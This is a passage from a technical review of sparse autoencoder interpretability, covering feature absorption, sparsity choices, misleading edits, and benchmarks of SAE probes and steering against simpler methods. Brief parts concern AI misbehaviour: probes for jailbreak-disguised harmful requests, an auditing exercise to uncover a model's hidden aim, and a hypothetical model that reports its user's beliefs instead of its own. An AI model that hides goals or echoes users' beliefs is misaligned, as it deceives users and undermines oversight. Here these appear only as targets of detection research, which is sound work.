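Absorption is one such mistake. Let s and w be orthogonal unit vectors, where s is the direction for "starts with S" and w is the direction for the word "short". The activation at "short" is then s + w, while the activation at any other word beginning with S is s plus something else. An SAE can represent "short" in two ways.

| Dictionary directions | Code for "short" | L0 | L1 | Error |
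|---|---|---|---|---|
| s and w | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| s and (s + w)/√2 | (0, 1.41) | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The second dictionary is sparser and reconstructs the activation just as well, so training favours it. Its encoder can keep the first latent inactive on "short" by taking the dot product with s − w, which gives 1 for s alone and 0 for s + w. Someone who looked at the texts that activate this latent would see only words beginning with S and would have no reason to suspect that it misses "short".

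Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found this case in a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 detected words beginning with S fairly well but did not activate on "short", where latent 1085 activated instead. To locate the first-letter information, they trained a probe for "starts with S" and compared its direction with those of the latents. Latent 1085 was only about a fifth as closely aligned with the probe as latent 6510, but it was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 usually was on other S-words, so it contributed about as much of the first-letter direction.

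The model also used this information. When the researchers asked it for the first letter of "short", removing latent 1085 reduced its preference for S far more than removing any other latent did. After they took the probe's direction out of latent 1085, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore represented the first letter of "short", but the SAE had assigned that information to a latent that a reader would name after the word itself.

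In artificial data, absorption appeared when one feature was active only if another was, just as "short" can be active only when "starts with S" is. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered them all. Language has many such hierarchies, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general latent did not activate at all and one other latent had by far the largest effect.

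Feature splitting is less harmful than absorption. In another SAE, one latent responded to words beginning with a lower-case "l" and another to words beginning with a capital "L", and a person can find both and use them together. With absorption, the missing cases could be spread over many latents named after particular words, which is a serious problem for anyone using a latent to detect bias or deception.

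### The wrong number of active latents

Absorption is more common in sparser SAEs, and in *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found another problem with allowing too few active latents. They created data in which five features were each active 40% of the time, so two were active on average, and the first tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an average of two active latents recovered all five features, but with an average of 1.8, it added some of the first feature to each of the other four latents, even though they had initialized it with the correct dictionary.

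Suppose feature A is present in 80% of the texts that contain feature B, both have strength one, and the SAE can use only its latent for B. With the correct direction, b, the reconstruction omits A in 80% of cases, for an average squared error of 0.8. With the mixed direction b + 0.8a, the error is 0.04 when A is present and 0.64 when it is absent, or 0.16 on average. Because training minimizes this error, it favors the mixed direction over the correct one. If two features rarely occur together, training can similarly subtract some of one from the direction for the other. For example, a latent for French poetry might include a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

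In a test with 50 features and an average of 11 active at a time, SAEs limited to five active latents had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary under the same limit had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, and here they would reject the correct dictionary. Allowing too few active latents mixed features in every latent. Allowing too many also mixed features, but many latents remained correct.

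The right number of active latents is unknown for real models, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring how similar the dictionary directions are, since mixing the same features into many latents makes them more alike. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the similarity rose sharply below about 200 active latents, and single properties were also easiest to detect from a few latents when the number active was near 200. Many published SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents. The measure changes little over a wide range, so it works better for detecting a number that is much too low than for finding the best one.

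Aiming for stability would lead to the opposite choice, a lower limit on active latents. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number of active latents from 32 to 80, the share of unstable latents rose from 5% to 12%. Getting the same latents in every run is therefore a poor way to choose the sparsity. A low limit also can't explain why the partly random SAEs did so well, since Korznikov and colleagues tried limits from 80 to 320.

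### Edits that open a dormant path

A similar doubt applies to low-rank methods. Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping a subspace's contents between two inputs, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does, can have the intended effect through a path the model does not normally use.

A network with three hidden neurons shows how this can happen. For an input x, the neurons have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The output therefore equals x, and its value comes entirely from the third neuron. The first neuron also carries x, but the output doesn't use it. The second neuron could affect the output, but it is always zero.

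A base input of 1 gives neurons (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Swapping the contents of the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (2, 2, 0) to the base neurons, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the source input. The swap appears to succeed completely even though the direction excludes the third neuron, the only one the network uses. It does so by copying the signal from the first neuron, which doesn't affect the output, into the dormant second one. Swapping either of those neurons alone would have left the output at 1.

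Wu and colleagues, some of whom developed DAS, replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues reported in practice to how those researchers trained and evaluated their subspaces.

The reply is reasonable, because a genuine direction can also have a part that doesn't affect the output. In the earlier network that computed "p and q", the output depended on the sum of the two neurons, and the direction for p was (0.94, 0.34). This direction splits into (0.30, −0.30), which leaves the sum unchanged, and (0.64, 0.64), which changes it. But the part that changes the sum already varies with p on ordinary inputs, unlike the second neuron in the three-neuron network, which never varies. Researchers can therefore check, before any edit, whether the part of a subspace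 that affects the output carries the variable. This check is harder in a large model, where a component may be nearly dormant rather than always zero.

### Keeping the error in place

Edits to an SAE's latents can mislead for another reason. If researchers change a latent and put the new reconstruction into the model, they also discard everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that avoids this. Let z be the original code, z′ the edited one and e the reconstruction error. Adding the error back gives

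h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

so the activation h changes only by the difference between the codes. Cunningham and colleagues used the same kind of edit when they changed "Bob" to "Vanessa".

Suppose an activation is (3, 1), and an SAE with no offset represents it with one latent, which has value 2.8 and points along the first axis. The reconstruction is (2.8, 0) and the error is (0.2, 1). Setting the latent to zero and inserting the reconstruction gives (0, 0), which also deletes the second coordinate. If the model's answer depends on that coordinate, the resulting change will look like an effect of the latent. The error-preserving edit adds the error back and gives (0.2, 1), so any effect comes from the change to the latent.

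In this example, the error still contains 0.2 of the feature that the researchers meant to remove, so the edit could make the feature seem less important than it is. Keeping the error also does not guarantee that the new activation resembles any that the model produces on real text. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend using latent values that occur naturally, comparing the result with equally large changes in other directions, and checking for effects on unrelated behaviour.

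### Evidence that a unit is the model's own

Lamsiyah and colleagues count an uncontrolled change in behaviour as weak evidence for a claim about a unit's role in the model's computation, and a targeted edit that has the predicted effect as moderate evidence. For stronger evidence, they ask for tests with changed meanings, controls for reconstruction error, and checks of whether the effect could have travelled by another path. Researchers making a claim about a circuit also have to test the proposed connections to later units.

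If deleting a unit leaves the output unchanged, the model may still use that unit, because a second path can produce the same output when the first is blocked. A successful edit, in turn, does not show that the unit has the right boundaries. In the "short" example, the experiments give good evidence that the model uses a direction for "starts with S", but not that either latent is the unit for it. Latent 6510 misses a word that has the feature, and latent 1085 combines the feature with the word itself.

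To establish that a latent is the model's own unit, researchers would therefore need to show that it is active wherever the model uses the feature and that editing it has the right effect. They would also need to find it again with other starting weights and sparsity levels, and show that it does better than comparable units from an untrained model or a partly random SAE. None of the SAE studies above runs all of these tests on the same latent.

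## Do sparse features beat simpler methods?

An SAE could be useful even if its latents are not the units the model itself uses. Researchers test this by comparing the SAE with simpler methods that have the same information, on tasks such as detecting a property of a text or changing what a model writes.

### Detecting a known property

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets, each built around one yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. They took the activation at the last token of each text from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For an SAE probe, they trained a linear classifier on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. They compared SAE probes with five methods that used the activations directly, including an ordinary linear classifier and a small neural network.

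They then tested whether adding SAE probes to a researcher's options would improve results on new texts, assuming the researcher picks whichever method does best on validation data. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the researcher would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance would fall slightly.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes brought no average improvement under any of the poor-data conditions they tested. They tried these conditions because SAEs might help more there, since a short list of meaningful latents gives a classifier fewer ways to go wrong. The tests included as few as two training examples, classes making up as little as 5% of the data, and training sets with up to half the labels flipped. They also included eight datasets in which the test texts differed from the training texts, for example because they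 were in another language.

A latent for the phrase "living room" detected it in English with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 after translation into French because the latent did not activate on the French phrase. (AUC is the chance that a text with the property scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.)

An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. It took each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, which can catch a property that the last token misses. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAE probes beat methods limited to the last token on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. But now only the SAE had access to the whole text. Taking the highest value of each raw coordinate is a poor substitute, because the coordinates have no special meaning. A better baseline learns which tokens to read:

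score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ·v), where the weights aₜ are the softmax of xₜ·q

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, q is the direction used to weight tokens by relevance, and v is the direction used to measure the property. Suppose three tokens score (4, 0, 0) along v and (3, 0, 0) along q. The last token alone gives 0, but the weights from q are about (0.91, 0.05, 0.05), so the pooled score is 3.6. With this baseline available, the SAE's win rate fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent gain had come from reading more tokens.

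The same researchers had published more favourable results a few months earlier. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they call the newer results "substantially more negative".

### Harmful requests in disguise

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful requests, using 4,046 prompts. Some of these prompts used jailbreaks, wording designed to get around a model's safety training. The main test used different datasets and jailbreaks, and included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

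A linear probe on the activations had an AUC of about 0.999 on this test. No single SAE latent could fit the training data. A group of about 20 could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. The team had expected the opposite. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

This was partly because the SAE had lost relevant information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions had an AUC only 0.002 lower than the original probe's on familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 lower on new kinds. These results contributed to the team's decision to give SAE research a lower priority.

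Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who discussed the results with the team, objected that even a perfect SAE might fail this test. A probe on a few latents generalises well only if harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, and it may not be. Smith and colleagues accept this possibility. We therefore can't tell from the failure whether the SAE's latents are wrong, but the linear probe is still the better starting point for anyone who needs to catch harmful prompts.

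### Changing what a model writes

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting a concept and for steering a model towards it. The concepts were published descriptions of SAE latents, 500 for each of four layers in two Gemma models. A language model wrote texts that did or did not express each concept, which gave the supervised methods 144 training examples per concept. For steering, a language model judge gave each answer 0 to 2 points each for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

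| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with low-rank updates (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent that supplied the description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | – |

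The difference of means, which subtracts average activations as the emotion and persona vectors do, beat the SAE on both tasks. In detection, however, most of the SAE's shortfall came from inaccurate descriptions of its latents. Using labelled examples to choose a different latent closed about nine-tenths of the gap. Even then, the SAE did barely better than a classifier that uses only word counts, not the model's activations.

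Better labels did not improve steering in *AxBench*, but they may have done so in a later study. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched latents to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts. With labels from several of the site's forums, SAE steering scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though still below prompting. The comparison favours the SAE, because they kept only the 50 best matches between latents and tags and so tested concepts that the SAE represented well. They also took the LoRA score from *AxBench* instead of running LoRA on the new concepts. Those concepts may have been easier, since prompting also scored higher on them than it had in *AxBench*.

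Surprisingly, the linear probes in the table detected concepts very well but steered worse than SAE latents. A small example suggests why. Let an activation be (c + n, n), where c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and n is unrelated variation. The best detector subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But the concept adds (1, 0), so steering along the detector's direction also changes the second coordinate, which the concept never affects. An SAE's dictionary directions describe what a latent adds to the activation, so they can be better for steering than for detection.

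### Making a model answer in another language

In *CLaS-Bench*, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering could make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. They asked 70 questions in each of 32 languages. They scored the answers by the harmonic mean of how often the answers were in the right language and how relevant they were.

| Method | Right language | Relevance | Combined |
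|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 83.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 |
| Language-specific neurons | 80.2 | 80.0 | 80.1 |
| Instruction in English | 54.8 | 88.5 | 67.7 |
| Linear probe | 34.0 | 85.2 | 48.6 |
| Difference of means in SAE code | 29.5 | 74.3 | 42.3 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 13.9 | 79.3 | 23.6 |
| PCA | 48.6 | 8.9 | 15.1 |

The gap between 84.5 and 42.3 is weaker evidence against sparse codes than it appears, because the two versions differ in more than the code. The best setting for the ordinary difference of means was in layer 20, while the SAE version used layer 25. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that, because of such differences, the gap can't be attributed to the SAE alone.

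The algebra gives another reason for caution. If each activation is h = b + Dz + e, where e is the SAE's error, then the average difference between two languages is

Δh = DΔz + Δe

If the average error does not differ, the SAE version would steer in exactly the same direction as the ordinary one. When both are applied in the same layer, any difference in their results would have to come from what the SAE missed or from the steering strength.

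The strengths are hard to compare because the SAE version sets the length of the change in the code, not in the activation. Suppose the change raises one latent and lowers another by the same amount, and their directions have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.8. A change of length 5 in the code then moves the activation by only 2.2. The paper lists a strength of 5 for the reported SAE result, although its text gives 15 as the best strength. The SAE version's main weakness was that it seldom changed the language, which we would expect if the push was too weak.

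The ranking of the simpler methods also varies. Prompting was far ahead in *AxBench* but well behind the difference of means here, partly because Llama usually ignored the instruction to respond in English. On a second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, which had no public SAE, prompting beat the difference of means by 90.2 to 83.1.

### Finding properties nobody had named

In all these tests, the researchers chose the property first. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), a position paper, argues that SAEs are weaker for acting on known concepts but especially powerful for discovering unknown ones.

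Both probing studies provide examples from comparing datasets. Smith and colleagues looked for latents that distinguished their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, and one of the best latents responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team removed such differences before training its probes. Removing them helped the linear probes too, so the published comparison understates the SAE's contribution.

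Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and ChatGPT text. A latent that fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. In another dataset, a latent described as responding to strings of numbers identified headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUC of 0.78, which suggests that this dataset also contains an accidental cue.

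But the SAE was not essential. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran their ordinary linear classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it also responded most to punctuation. The SAE was more convenient because its latents already had descriptions and could separate several cues that a single classifier would combine. Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone, unless they had read the data themselves.

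SAEs can also help compare a model before and after an update, as Kassem and colleagues did. But Marks says that a simpler method, searching the training data by meaning, was a good alternative to SAEs in an exercise where teams had to uncover a model's hidden aim.

### Naming what drives a brain response

Neuroscientists can predict brain activity from a language model's activations, but they can't learn from the prediction alone which properties of a sentence matter. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) used SAE latents to identify these properties. Eight people listened to 200 sentences in a brain scanner. For each voxel, a small patch of brain tissue, the researchers selected a few latents from a Matryoshka SAE with about 32,000. They also included surprisal, a measure of how unexpected the words are.

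An average of 18 latents per voxel predicted the responses nearly as well as all 2,304 coordinates of the activation. The latents' meanings also fitted earlier findings. For 156 of the 160 voxels that respond more to abstract sentences, the model included a latent for descriptions of places, which predicted a weaker response. For voxels that respond to how hard a sentence is to process, surprisal alone did as well as the full model.

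The more original result comes from 32 of the voxels that earlier work had left unexplained. The same latents kept predicting the responses of these voxels, and those latents related to people, emotions and relationships. The researchers then searched 1,490 similar voxels for the same pattern. In the five participants with enough matches, 80.3% of the matching voxels lay in a brain area associated with thinking about other people's minds, compared with 23.3% of voxels that the latents predicted well but with a different pattern. The search did not use location, which makes the overlap more convincing. But three participants showed no clear pattern, and nobody tested separately where this area lay in each person's brain.

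Sparsity was not necessary for a compact prediction. Paris and Finn needed only about 20 directions for their recordings, using a low-rank method. But those directions had no names, whereas a person can name a latent by looking up the texts that activate it. These names still need to be interpreted carefully. One frequently selected latent fires only on a sentence's first token, so its average over the sentence measures length and would be twice as high for 10 tokens as for 20.

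### Removing a cue without labels for it

Marks and colleagues used SAEs to remove an unwanted cue from a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies. If every nurse in the training data is a woman and every professor is a man, the labels for profession and gender are identical, so a probe trained on them can't separate the two. Their method, sparse feature circuits, traces which latents influence the classifier's decision. A person then looks at what those latents respond to and deletes the ones that concern gender.

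Marks considers this more impressive than discovering the cue, because it works without labelled data that separates gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later proved effective too. Marks accepts that the task was therefore easier than it had seemed, and is now less confident that the method will work on harder tasks, where no list of words captures the cue.

### Known targets and open questions

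The position paper's distinction explains the probing results well, but several findings do not fit it. In *AxBench*, SAE latents steered better than supervised probes, even though the concept was known and labelled. In *CLaS-Bench*, the SAE version beat linear discriminant analysis, even though the latter had labels for every language. Language-specific neurons scored 80.1 on the same task, so intervening on a small set of units can work well for a known target.

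Another exception comes from a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the vote contradicted 25% of the labels. On the sentences where the vote and label differed, a single SAE latent agreed with the vote much more often than a linear classifier trained on the original labels. The latent was useful for finding faulty labels because it had not learned to reproduce them. But the two were about equally accurate across all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse where the labels were right.

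The biography example suggests that whether labels are available matters more than whether the target is known. Everyone knew that gender was the problem, but the training data gave no way to isolate it. Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unexpected problems, and most of the rest to cases like this one. For example, it may be hard to collect data that distinguishes a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what its user believes. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would be common, since a team willing to put serious effort into interpretability could instead use that effort to collect better data.
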